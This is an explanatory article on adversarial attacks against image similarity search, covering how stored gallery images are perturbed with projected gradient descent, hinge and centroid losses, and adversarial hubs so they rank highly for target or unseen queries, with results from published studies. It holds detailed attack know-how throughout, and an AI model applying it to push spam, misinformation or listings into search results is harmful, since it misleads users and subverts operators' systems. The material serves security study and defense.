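# Perturbing stored images to raise their rank in similarity search

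## What does it mean to attack image search through the stored images?

Image similarity search finds pictures by what they show. A shopper photographs a lamp and an app returns lamps that look like it. Someone types "dog on a beach" and a photo library brings up dogs on beaches, even if nobody labelled them. To compare pictures, a neural network turns each one into a list of numbers. Small, deliberate changes to an image, too faint for most people to notice, can greatly change the numbers the network computes from it. So a person who can add a picture to the collection can try to alter its pixels until it comes up near the top for searches it does not match.

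Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, defined this attack in general terms and gave the example of a seller who doctors a product photo so that a shop's visual search ranks it higher. They call it a candidate attack because the stored images are the candidates for a place in the results. The attacker does not change the user's query.

### How the engine ranks its images

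The engine has two parts, an embedding model and a gallery. The embedding model is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training moves the vectors of similar images closer together and those of dissimilar images farther apart. The gallery, often called the database, is the collection of stored images. The operator runs each one through the model once, in advance, and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the model turns it into a vector. The engine then sorts the gallery by closeness to that vector and shows the user the first few images.

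The query can also be text. Models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions and place both in a shared space, so that a caption is near the pictures it describes.

Some engines measure closeness as the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the query's vector f(q) and a stored image's vector f(c), written d(q, c) = ‖f(q) − f(c)‖. Others use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) attacks systems of this second kind. For vectors of length one, both measures give the same order, because d² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle, so a smaller angle always means a shorter distance. Either way, users see only the order of the results, in which the rank of a stored image c for a query q is one plus the number of other stored images that lie closer to q.

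### Small changes within a budget

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's output to one the attacker chose. For images, researchers usually enforce the similarity with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Values in a colour image usually run from 0 to 255 in each of the red, green and blue channels, so with ε = 8/255 a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change. For product photos, Zhou and colleagues use budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 3, 8 and 15 steps out of 255, while Zhang and colleagues allow 16 steps.

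Both groups search for the best change with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the image's vector approaches a position where it would rank well. The gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel to lower the loss. The attacker moves every pixel one small step in that direction, clips any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit, and repeats from the new image. Zhou and colleagues take 10 to 30 steps, and Zhang and colleagues take 1,000.

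Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. A white-box attacker has them for the victim model, which is the embedding model the search engine runs. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic for the many systems that run public models such as CLIP, and they add that the attacker need not know what else is in the gallery. NIST gives a more cautious reason for studying white-box attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attackers don't have the parameters. Some send the victim model one trial image after another and keep the changes that help. Others optimise the image on a surrogate model, which they can fully inspect, and hope that the changes also work on the victim model. An attack that does work on both is said to transfer.

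### Moving the query, moving a stored image, changing the model

Much of the research on fooling image search alters the query rather than the stored images. *QAIR* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) perturbed query images so that none of the original top results remained. It succeeded 98% of the time against Bing Visual Search, after an average of 33 trial searches. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) attacked systems that locate a robot or vehicle by matching its camera view to stored geo-tagged photos. With perturbations limited to 1/255, two current models put a correct place first for at most 0.2% of queries.

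An altered query does this much damage because the engine ranks every stored image by its distance from the query, so changing the query can reorder the whole gallery. Altering a stored image changes only that image's distance. The other images keep theirs, and each moves by at most one place in the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues tested both attacks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, a change that anyone would notice in a photograph. Altering the query lifted one chosen image from the middle of the list to the top 0.2% on average, but the five images that had matched the query best fell to about 34% of the way down the list. Altering the chosen image itself lifted it only to the top 2.1%, but left the rest of the list as it was.

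Inserting an image can still displace the correct result from first place. Zhang and colleagues added one altered image to a gallery of 5,000 photographs that users search by caption. The share of captions for which the correct photograph ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, usually because the altered image had taken its place. The share for which it ranked in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, so a user would see one odd result above otherwise normal ones.

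An altered query is easier to detect than an altered stored image. In *Multi-Expert Adversarial Attack Detection in Person Re-identification Using Context Inconsistency*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) study systems that match pedestrians across cameras. They found that the results for an altered query lie further from the query, and from each other, than the results for an ordinary one, and they built a detector that uses this difference. A single promoted image gives such a detector little evidence, since the query is unaltered and the other results are still similar to each other.

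Two images are always equally far from each other, but they can rank differently in each other's lists of nearest neighbours. Suppose a query A is at position 0 on a line, an altered image B is at 4, and three other stored images are at −1, −2 and −3. A is B's nearest neighbour, at distance 4, because the other three are at distances 5, 6 and 7 from B. But B is only fourth on A's list, because the other three are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from A. If a thousand images between −3 and 0 replaced those three, B would drop to place 1,001 on A's list, even though neither A nor B had moved and A was still B's nearest neighbour.

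For the attacker, this means the image has to get closer to the query than its rivals, and a query in a crowded part of the space has many of them. The same asymmetry also helps the attacker. As *Fast Search with Poor OCR* (2019) explains, in high-dimensional spaces some vectors, called hubs, are likely to be the nearest neighbour of many others, while "anti-hubs" are nearest to none. Hubs occur naturally, but Zhang and colleagues made one deliberately. It ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, compared with 102 for the unaltered image that ranked first most often. Unlike an altered query, which affects only one search, a stored image can appear in anyone's results.

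Poisoning the training data is a different attack, although the terms used for the two overlap. *Clean Image May be Dangerous* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on deep hashing, a form of image search that shortens each vector to a string of bits. The attacker trains a surrogate model and picks an ordinary image, say of a dog, as the trigger. The attacker then perturbs images from an unwanted category so that training on them shifts the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the dog image with the wrong label would. Once the operator adds these images to the training set and retrains, a user who searches with the unaltered dog image gets results from the unwanted category. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time even when the surrogate was trained on only a small part of the data.

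A poisoning attack has no effect until the operator retrains the model. A candidate-side attack works on the existing model as soon as the engine indexes the altered image. NIST's scheme separates attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model, and a candidate-side attack is of the second kind. Some authors nonetheless use "poisoned gallery" to mean a gallery with one altered image and an unaltered model.

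### Who could insert an image, and why

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), a paper on detecting planted items in search indexes, assumes the attacker has permission to add or change an item, a sample of users' queries, and knowledge of the embedding model. Many people have that permission, but the queries and knowledge of the model are much harder to get.

Sellers are the most obvious attackers. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that a shop can hardly photograph its entire catalogue, so item providers often supply the pictures, which influence the ranking. A seller whose kettle appears when people search for toasters, or for a rival's kettle, gets customers without paying for an advertisement. The market is large. Think with Google, the company's marketing site, says that people make more than 25 billion searches a month with Google Lens,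 its camera search tool, and that one in five shows commercial intent, or about five billion a month.

Social media users can also insert images. Zhang and colleagues expect them to post spam and misinformation that they want more people to see. The paper also describes attackers who only want to clog the results with meaningless images. These attackers can ignore the perturbation budget because their images have no message to preserve.

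Owners of web pages also have a motive, since a higher-ranked image would bring them visitors. Google's Dounia Berrada, interviewed by McHugh-Johnson (2026) in *Ask a Techspert*, likens the company's visual search backend to a library of billions of web results, and outsiders own most of those pages. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Search Console gains Lens and Circle to Search data, without queries* that, since September 2026, owners have been able to see which of their pages appeared in searches made with an image, and how often, but not the images that people searched with. A dishonest owner could therefore check whether an altered picture was appearing more often, but would have to optimise it on proxy queries taken from another source.

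Attackers may have the motive and opportunity to use gradients without actually using them. NIST recounts a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred these images rather than running an optimisation. A seller may well choose a misleading product photo over PGD for the same purpose. But the photo has to look like what the shopper wants, while an image perturbed with PGD can rank highly without that resemblance.

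### The objection that galleries are closed

Researchers who study person re-identification, the matching of pedestrians across cameras, have mostly excluded this attack. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who perturbs queries and never touches the gallery. They call this assumption reasonable because galleries are "very large (usually secured)" and altering many gallery images takes a long time, and they cite six earlier papers that assume the same. The view is still current. Kira and colleagues treat the database as built offline and read-only, and rule attacks on its images out of scope.

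The argument about time depends on what the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the system to return the wrong people, and doing this through the gallery would indeed require altering a great many images. An attacker who wants to promote an image needs to alter only that image, and can optimise it once before uploading it. Wang and colleagues do not mention that a larger gallery makes promotion harder because it puts more competing images near each query.

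The security argument holds for some galleries but not others. Nobody outside the operating company uploads pictures to a delivery robot's map, so the read-only assumption looks right there. It is wrong for a marketplace, which takes in pictures from strangers. Surveillance footage falls in between, because its gallery is closed to uploads but stores images of whoever walks past the cameras. Wang and colleagues test an attack that puts printable patterns on clothing, but they test it only on queries. Their threat model excludes the question of whether such a pattern could raise the rank of its wearer's stored image.

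Altering the query is also difficult in practice, because the query belongs to the user. Zhou and colleagues imagine a "man-in-the-middle", such as a malicious advertising company, who intercepts the picture on its way to the engine. That takes much more effort than listing a product for sale, so for open galleries the candidate-side attack seems to me the wrong one to rule out.

### Two measures of success

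Papers report success in two ways, and the same attack can look strong by one measure and weak by the other. The top-k rate is the share of queries for which the promoted image is among the first k results. Zhang and colleagues write it as R@k and report it for k = 1, 5 and 10. The rank percentile is the image's place in the full ranking divided by the size of the gallery, so 0% is the top. Zhou and colleagues use this measure and pair images with queries at random, so the average before any attack is 50%.

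In a large gallery, the percentile makes an attack look more effective than it is. Zhou and colleagues altered product photos from eBay with ε = 0.03, optimising each image for five target queries, and the average percentile fell from 50% to 1.0%. In a gallery of 60,000 images, 1.0% is place 600, which is further than shoppers are likely to scroll. With a single target query they report 0.0%, but that figure is rounded, and in a gallery of the same size it covers anything down to about place 30.

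Averaging percentile ranks across queries also hides how often an image reaches the top results. Suppose an image has an average percentile rank of 1% over five queries in a gallery of 60,000. It could rank 600th for every query, which gives a top-10 rate of zero. Or it could rank first for four queries and 3,000th for the fifth, which gives a top-10 rate of 80%. The average is about the same in both cases, but only the second is useful to the seller.

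The top-k rate is closer to what users see, but it means little without the size of the gallery. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the gallery has 200 bird photographs, so an unaltered image picked at random would reach the top ten for about one query in twenty. In their gallery of 5,000 photographs, it would do so for one query in 500, and in a shop with a million product photos, for one in 100,000.

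## How is an image altered so that it ranks first for chosen queries?

Suppose a seller of kettles wants one product photo to come first whenever a shopper searches with any of ten particular photos of toasters. Those ten photos are the target queries. Zhou and colleagues write the seller's aim as a search for the perturbation r, within the budget ε, that makes the sum of the image's ranks as small as possible:

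minimise Σ_q Rank(q, c + r), where no pixel value of r exceeds ε in size

Here c is the seller's photo and the sum runs over the target queries q. PGD can't minimise this sum directly, because rank changes in jumps. If the photo is ranked 400th, a tiny change that brings it slightly closer to the query will usually leave it ranked 400th. The gradient is then zero and gives no direction. The Candidate Attack therefore replaces rank with a loss that changes smoothly as the image's vector moves.

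### From rank to a loss

To come first for a query q, the promoted image c has to be closer to q than every other stored image x is. Each of these requirements is an inequality, d(q, c) < d(q, x), and Zhou and colleagues turn each one into a hinge term:

[d(q, c) − d(q, x)]₊

The small plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. If c is 0.9 from the query and x is 0.7 from it, the term is 0.2. Once c is closer than x, the term is zero, and moving c even closer gains nothing. The loss is the sum of these terms over all target queries and all stored images:

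L(c) = Σ_q Σ_x [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]₊

With ten target queries and a gallery of 60,000 images, the loss has 600,000 terms. It reaches zero only when no stored image is closer to any target query than c is.

Zhou and colleagues based their loss on the triplet loss used to train many embedding models. A triplet loss compares a query with an image that matches it and an image that does not, and it is positive until the match is closer to the query by a fixed margin. Training lowers the loss by changing the model's parameters, while the attack keeps them fixed and changes the pixels of one image. The attack also drops the margin, so a tie with another image counts as success.

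The gradient of L has a simple form. The other stored images don't move, so every d(q, x) is a constant. Each term that is still above zero contributes the gradient of d(q, c), and the rest contribute nothing. For a given query, the number of terms above zero is the number of stored images closer than c, which is the rank of c minus one. So, leaving ties aside,

∇L(c) = Σ_q (Rank(q, c) − 1) · ∇d(q, c)

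A query for which the image ranks 3,000th gets a weight of 2,999, while one for which it ranks 11th gets a weight of 10. The attack therefore focuses mostly on the queries where the image ranks worst. This suits an attacker who wants a good average rank better than a seller who might give up on one query to reach the first page for another.

To compute the constants d(q, x), the attacker needs the vectors of the other stored images as well as the model and the queries. Zhou and colleagues use the whole test set as the gallery and give the attack access to all of it. A seller on a public marketplace could download part of the catalogue and use that instead, though the paper doesn't test how well a sample would work.

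### The pixel updates

The attack starts from the unaltered image and repeats one update:

c_{t+1} = Clip( c_t − α · sign(∇L(c_t)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same step α. Clip keeps the result within the budget and the valid range.

At ε = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, Zhou and colleagues' settings give ten steps of 1/255 each. A pixel value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches its limit on the third. The remaining steps affect only values whose gradient changes sign along the way. At ε = 0.3, the attack takes 30 steps of 0.01, just enough to move a pixel value by the full 0.3.

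### A case small enough to compute by hand

The loss is a proxy for rank, and a lower loss does not always mean a better rank. In the following example, all vectors lie on a circle of radius one, where the straight-line distance between two points separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2). The target queries are at 0° and 90°. The gallery holds two other images, at 10° and 80°, so each query has one image 0.174 away and another 1.286 away. The table compares three positions for the promoted image.

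| Promoted image at | Distance to query at 0° | Distance to query at 90° | Loss | Place for query at 0° | Place for query at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.765 | 0.765 | 1.18 | second | second |
| 10° | 0.174 | 1.286 | 1.11 | tied for first | tied for second |
| 5° | 0.087 | 1.351 | 1.24 | first | third |

At 45°, the image is farther from each query than that query's good match is, by 0.765 − 0.174 = 0.591, and the two terms add up to 1.18. At 5°, the query at 0° adds nothing to the total, but both other images are closer than this one to the query at 90°, which adds terms of 1.177 and 0.066, for a total of 1.24.

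The image ranks strictly first for a query only at 5°, the position with the highest loss of the three. It averages second place at both 45° and 5°, because it ranks second for both queries at 45° and first and third at 5°. But 5° has a better top-1 rate, at 50% against zero for 45°.

PGD would not stay at 5° either. There the image ranks first for the near query and third for the far one, so their weights are zero and two, and the update moves the image back towards 90°. Between 10° and 45° the image ranks second for both queries and the weights are equal, but a small move towards 0° shortens the near distance by more than it lengthens the far one. The image therefore moves down to 10° and stops there, tied with a rival. At exactly 45° the two effects cancel, so an image that starts there does not move along the circle, even though the loss is lower on both sides.

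### How far the promoted images rose

Zhou and colleagues ran the white-box attack on three collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, all in greyscale and 28 pixels square. Stanford Online Products has 120,000 eBay product photos. They attacked every image in each test set once, with 1, 2, 5 or 10 target queries picked at random from the same set. The average rank percentile was 50% before the attack, and the averages after it for the smallest and largest budgets were as follows.

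| Gallery | ε | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 36.6 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Online Products | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Online Products | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Changing pixels by at most 1% of their range moved an average product photo from the middle of the list to 0.0% of the way down for one query and 2.6% for ten. In a gallery of 60,000 photos, about half the dataset, those ranks are roughly the first 30 places and place 1,560. A change this small could plausibly help a seller targeting one query make a sale, but the average rank for ten random queries is still far from the first page.

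The method originated in these experiments, which used networks that are small by today's standards. The network for digits and clothing has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. The network for products is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network from 2015, and it ranked a correct match first for only 63.1% of ordinary queries. Zhang and colleagues attacked much larger models four years later.

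Zhou and colleagues trained networks on the digits with two distance measures and two training losses, and the attack worked on all of them. At ε = 0.3, a single-query attack reached a rank of between 1.8% and 5.8%, depending on the network. Networks trained with a contrastive loss were slightly more resistant than those trained with a triplet loss. The paper suggests this is because contrastive training packs the images of each class more tightly.

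### Why photographs are easier to promote than digits

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, repeated the attack with newly trained models and added photographs of birds and cars. With one target query and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the rank percentile fell to 0.0% for birds, 0.2% for cars and 0.1% for products. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell only to 31.7% with the same budget.

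One explanation is the number of pixel values. Zhou and colleagues quote an argument by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues about a single unit that multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, the output changes by ε · n · h, where h is the average size of the weights, so the total change grows with n while the change per pixel stays tiny. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. The photographs enter the ResNet-18 as 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values, which is 192 times as many. This factor is only a rough guide, because a real network has many units and its weights need not be equally large.

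The 2021 paper also suggests that difficult datasets leave a model in a worse state after training, and that models in commercial use are therefore likely to be vulnerable. That doesn't follow from these experiments, because the photographs differ from the digits and clothing in image size, network and difficulty all at once, and the results can't show which of the three matters. The type of distance seems to matter least. A digit model that used straight-line distance, as the product model did, still left the average image at 39.0% when ε was 0.01.

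### Why several queries are harder than one

On product photos, raising the limit on pixel changes (ε) soon stopped helping. With ten target queries, the image's rank percentile was 2.6% at ε = 0.01 and 1.5% at both 0.03 and 0.06. Since doubling the limit made no difference, the more likely obstacle was that the target queries required moving the image's vector in different directions.

An image can't be close to two queries that are far from each other. Zhou and colleagues gave this reason in 2021, along with the difficulty of the optimisation. By the triangle inequality, the distances from the image c to the two queries add up to at least the distance between them. In the circle example, the queries are 1.414 apart, so the image is always at least 0.707 from one of them, while each query has a real match at a distance of 0.174.

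Ranking first gets harder as the number of queries grows. If ten queries are unit vectors at right angles to each other, no unit vector can be closer than 1.17 to all of them at once. An unrelated image, at right angles to a query, is 1.41 away from it. The promoted image can therefore rank above the vast majority of unrelated images but below every real match, which would put it in the top few percent but not on the first page. The results for several product queries look much like this.

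The 2021 experiments also suggest that the 2020 figures for several queries were optimistic, although the result for one query barely changed. With two target queries, product photos reached only 3.2% at 8/255, compared with 0.3% in 2020 at nearly the same budget. In a gallery of 60,000, that is place 1,920 instead of place 180. At 2/255, car photos reached 0.5% with one target query and 26.6% with ten. Between the two papers, Zhou and colleagues changed the training procedure and the number of PGD steps, and in 2021 they scaled all vectors to length one, so it is hard to say which change weakened the attack.

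Random target queries are a harsh test, though, because a seller would pick queries that resemble each other, such as ten photos of toasters, and their vectors would already be close together. Zhou and colleagues have indirect evidence that this helps. They also ran the attack in reverse, pushing an image down the list, with queries drawn from those nearest to it. On digits at a budget of 77/255, the image fell to 69.9% with one query and to 69.1% with ten, a small difference that they attribute to the queries being alike. The two attacks aren't directly comparable, because moving away from ten points is easier than approaching all ten. Still, an attacker with a narrow set of targets would probably do better than the table above suggests.

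### Pulling an image straight towards one query

An earlier, simpler version of the attack doesn't compare the image with competing images. In *Adversarial Metric Attack for Person Re-identification*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2019) altered the gallery, the stored images that a re-identification system searches. Most work in that field doesn't alter the gallery.

Attacks at the time were designed for classifiers and were poorly suited to re-identification systems. A re-identification network often learns as a classifier, with one class per person, but the operator then discards the classes and uses only the distances between vectors. An attack on the classifier pushes an image across the boundary between two classes. Bai and colleagues point out that two images can both cross a boundary and remain about as far apart as before, so the search results hardly change. They therefore designed their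 attack to change the distances directly.

In their targeted attack, the loss is the squared straight-line distance between the stored image x and a query photo p, called the probe, of a different person:

x_{t+1} = Clip( x_t − α · sign(∇‖f(p) − f(x_t)‖²) )

Changing the minus sign in the update to a plus pushes a stored image of the right person away from the probe. Bai and colleagues call this the non-targeted attack.

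Almost all of their measurements are of the non-targeted version. They used a ResNet-50 on Market-1501, a standard set of pedestrian photos, and let each pixel value change by at most 5 out of 255. The mean average precision, a score that is high when the correct images are near the top, fell from 77.5% to 7.1% after a single large step and to 0.4% with repeated small steps. These results are good evidence for repeating the steps, and they show how far a faint perturbation can move a vector. They are weaker evidence about promotion, because a promoted image has to arrive at one particular place, whereas almost any direction will move an image away from a probe.

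The paper gives examples of promotion but no success rate for targeted promotion. In one example, the attack raised the similarity between a probe and a photo of the wrong person from 0.120 to 0.803. That photo outranked the photo of the right person only because the attack had also altered the right one, lowering its similarity from 0.829 to 0.105. In another example, altered photos fill many of the top places, including photos of men in the results for a woman.

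With a single target query, this attack and the Candidate Attack are nearly the same. The gradient of the hinge loss is then the gradient of the distance multiplied by the rank minus one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient is multiplied by a positive number or the distance is squared. The two attacks therefore take identical steps until the image ranks first. After that, the hinge loss no longer changes the image, while the distance loss keeps moving it closer to the query. An attacker with one target query can therefore ignore the rest of the gallery without weakening the attack.

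With several queries the losses do differ, and Zhou and colleagues argue that the plain sum of distances is the worse choice. On a flat plane, every point on the straight line between two queries has the same total distance to them, even though the image might rank well at one point and badly at another. The hinge loss can differ between these points because it also depends on where the rivals are.

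They tested both losses on digits at ε = 0.3. The hinge loss reached 17.9% with ten target queries, 13.0% with five and 9.1% with two, while the distance loss reached 22.2%, 15.9% and 9.5%. The gap grows with the number of queries, as expected from the argument. But the results also differed with one query, 2.1% against 3.0%, where the two losses should have produced the same steps. Something else in the set-up must have differed, such as how the two versions measured distance, and it may explain part of the other gaps too.

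The hinge loss is not always better, either. In the circle example, the sum of the straight-line distances is lowest at 0° and at 90°, where the promoted image coincides with one of the two queries and ranks strictly first for it. The hinge loss stops at 10° with a tie. If the attacker instead sums the squared distances, which is equivalent to aiming at the average of the queries, the lowest point is 45°, where the image ranks second for both.

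### One perturbation for many images

So far each image has needed its own run of PGD. A seller with thousands of listings might prefer to compute one perturbation and add it to every photo. Zhou and colleagues tried this by adding up the hinge loss over a whole set of images C while adjusting a single shared r:

minimise Σ_{c in C} L(c + r), where no pixel value of r exceeds ε in size

A single perturbation, made from 5% of the MNIST test set (about 500 digits) for one target query, raised those digits from an average of 50% of the way down the ranking to 18.1%. A perturbation made for one digit alone reached 2.1%, so a shared perturbation is much less effective. In a gallery of 10,000 digits, these results correspond to place 1,810 for the shared perturbation and place 210 for the individual one.

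The same perturbation did almost as well on digits not used to make it, raising them to 18.5%. Zhou and colleagues think this may be because digits of the same class look so alike. On Fashion-MNIST, whose classes are more varied, the shared perturbation worked better overall, but the gap between the images used to make it and other images was wider. With one model, it raised the first group to 5.7% and the second to 8.5%. Zhou and colleagues report no such test on product photos, where a seller would want to use the perturbation.

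The paper calls the second group of digits "unseen", which refers to the images that receive the perturbation, not to the target query. The attacker already had that query when making the perturbation, so the 18.5% does not measure how the altered digits would rank for a query the attacker had never seen.

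## Can an image be promoted for queries the attacker has never seen?

A seller of kettles can guess that shoppers will search for toasters, but can't know which words they will type or which photos they will take. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024), a study of text search, describes three kinds of attacker. The first knows every target query, as the Candidate Attack assumes. The second knows only the topic and has a small sample of queries about it. The third wants to rank high for queries on any subject, and also has only a sample. The last two succeed if their content ranks high for queries outside the sample.

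An attacker can imitate natural hubs, which are unaltered images that rank highly for many different queries. This could promote an image for queries the attacker has never seen, even though the average product photo failed to reach the first page when the attack targeted just ten random known queries.

### Hubs that form by accident

In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) define N_k(x) as the number of other items in a collection of vectors that have x among their k nearest neighbours. Every item has exactly k nearest neighbours, so the average N_k(x) is always k. The number of dimensions affects how evenly the counts are distributed across items.

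To show this, they drew 10,000 random points and set k to 5. In three dimensions, the counts spread evenly around five. In 100 dimensions, a few points were hubs with very high counts. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetric distribution, rose from 0.12 in three dimensions to 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Across 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to be higher in those with more dimensions (rank correlation 0.62).

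Hubs form near the middle of the data. As *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains, the items closest to the mean are the likeliest hubs, and this tendency grows with the number of dimensions. The reason is visible in the average squared distance between an item z and queries x whose mean is μ:

average of ‖x − z‖² = average of ‖x − μ‖² + ‖z − μ‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every item, so the item nearest the mean is also nearest to the queries on average.

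Radovanović and colleagues found no such skew in one combination, normally distributed points compared by cosine similarity. These points surround the origin evenly, so no direction is more central than any other. Under cosine similarity, then, hubs form only if the vectors tend to point in a common direction.

### Aiming at the average query

To make their adversarial hub, Zhang and colleagues move an image to where a natural one would form. The attacker takes a sample of n queries, scales each query's vector to length one and averages them:

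m = (1/n) Σ_q f(q) / ‖f(q)‖

This average, m, is the centroid of the sample. The attacker then picks any image c, such as an advertisement, and uses PGD to find the perturbation r that turns its vector as far as possible towards m:

maximise cos( f(c + r), m ), where no pixel value of r exceeds ε in size

Unlike the hinge loss, the formula does not use the gallery. It also reduces the queries to one vector, so a PGD step takes no longer with ten thousand queries than with ten.

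Aiming at the centroid is the same as maximising the image's average similarity to the sample queries, because

(1/n) Σ_q cos( f(c + r), f(q) ) = ‖m‖ · cos( f(c + r), m )

and the length of m is fixed. Ben-Tov and Sharif reach the same formula for text search. They start from what the attacker really wants, which is a high probability of appearing in the top k for a query drawn at random from the target topic. Average similarity is only an estimate of this, but in their experiments passages with a higher average also appeared in the top results more often.

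The centroid attack uses every query in the sample and gives each the same weight, so their peculiarities largely cancel out, leaving what the queries have in common. With the hinge loss, the most unusual queries have the most influence, because the image ranks worst for them. That makes sense for an attacker who needs to rank well for those exact queries, but it generalizes poorly to new queries, which will be unusual in other ways. Zhang and colleagues don't test the two losses side by side, so the size of the centroid's advantage on new queries is unknown.

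### A test in which the attacker knows 100 of 25,000 captions

The main test uses the same gallery of 5,000 photographs as before, from the standard MS COCO dataset. Each photograph has five captions, and these 25,000 captions are the queries. The embedding model is ImageBind, a public model that places images, text, audio and three other kinds of input in one space. The attacker has its parameters. In each trial, the attacker gets 100 random captions and a random photograph from the gallery, and may change each pixel value by up to 16/255. Zhang and colleagues made 100 hubs this way and inserted them one at a time.

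On average, a hub ranked first for 85.1% of the captions, in the top five for 98.1% and in the top ten for 99.0%. The top-1 rate had a standard deviation of only 3.1 percentage points, so the starting photograph and the sample of captions made little difference. The 100 known captions are 0.4% of the total, so nearly all of the successes were on captions the attacker had never seen.

The most frequent natural hub ranked first 102 times, and most of those results were also wrong, since each photograph has only five captions of its own. On three other embedding models, the top-1 rate was between 62.0% and 97.6% when the attacker had the parameters of the model being attacked.

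For text queries, the hub beats most of the real matches, whereas an image placed between several product photos lost to the real match for each of them. In ImageBind, a photograph's cosine similarity to its own captions averages 0.311, while the hub's similarity to captions in general averages 0.392. The hub is therefore usually closer to a caption than the right photograph is. It is much harder to make a hub rank highly for image queries.

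Text search is also harder to attack this broadly. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that an attacker who targets queries on all subjects has to insert relatively many passages. A single passage could do well only on a narrower target. In one test, it reached the top ten for more than 65% of unseen queries about a chosen concept. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the looser alignment between text and images, which lets one image come close to many captions.

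### Why 100 captions are enough

The top-1 rate levelled off at about 85% once the sample reached 100 captions, and larger samples added little. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the captions' vectors lie close enough together for 100 of them to represent the rest. Their published averages allow a rough check. The centroid of all the captions has an average cosine similarity of 0.454 to the individual captions. Because each caption's vector has length one, 0.454 is also the length L of that centroid. If an attacker averages n captions drawn at random, the cosine between the result and the true centroid is about

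L / √( L² + (1 − L²)/n )

This gives 0.45 for one caption, 0.85 for ten, 0.98 for 100 and 0.998 for 1,000. The altered image has a cosine of 0.86 with the centroid, which is its average similarity of 0.392 divided by L. With 100 captions, then, the attacker's estimate of the target is closer to it than the image PGD produces.

The same formula shows that if the captions pointed evenly in all directions, L would be close to zero and the attack would have no centre to aim at. Ben-Tov and Sharif found a related pattern among nine text models. Those whose vectors crowd into one part of the space tended to be easier to attack.

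Zhang and colleagues also tried other definitions of the centre. A trimmed centroid reached a top-1 rate of 84.0%, and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the sample, reached 85.3%. The medoid, the one real query closest to the others, reached only 11.8%, though that is still nearly 3,000 captions, far more than any natural hub reached. The paper concludes that the attack isn't tied to a particular kind of centre, but the medoid's result suggests that, to work well, the centre needs to combine many captions, as the other three do, so that their peculiarities cancel. The medoid is a single caption, and a typical caption has a cosine of just 0.454 with the true centroid.

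A larger perturbation budget raised the top-1 rate from 62.8% at 8/255 to 85.1% at 16/255 and 90.5% at 32/255, but only to 91.5% at 64/255. At 8/255, the rate varied a lot between hubs, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. The top-10 rate was already 96.4% at that budget, so an attacker who only needs to reach the top 10 could use 8/255 instead of 16/255 with little loss of success.

### When the sample comes from somewhere else

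In the main test, the sample and the test queries come from the same 25,000 captions, but an outsider would usually have only proxy queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn what kind of queries a system accepts or copy the examples in its public demo, and then choose a similar public dataset.

They tested this with text from three other datasets: MSR-VTT (captions for video clips), AudioCaps (descriptions of sounds) and CUB-200 (text about bird species). MS COCO was still the gallery and the source of the real queries. The table gives the share of MS COCO captions for which a general hub, one meant for every query, ranked first or in the top ten.

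| Source of the sample | Top-1 rate | Top-10 rate | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 85.1% | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| MSR-VTT | 35.8% | 76.8% | 2.7 |
| AudioCaps | 10.6% | 41.9% | 17.0 |
| CUB-200 | 4.8% | 23.0% | 42.4 |

Under such shifts, the top-1 rate falls by more than half with the best of the three proxies and by about 94% with the worst, so the paper's description of the attack as robust to them is too generous. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because averaging more captions only reduces random error. The centroid of a million bird descriptions would still be in the wrong place for captions about kitchens and buses.

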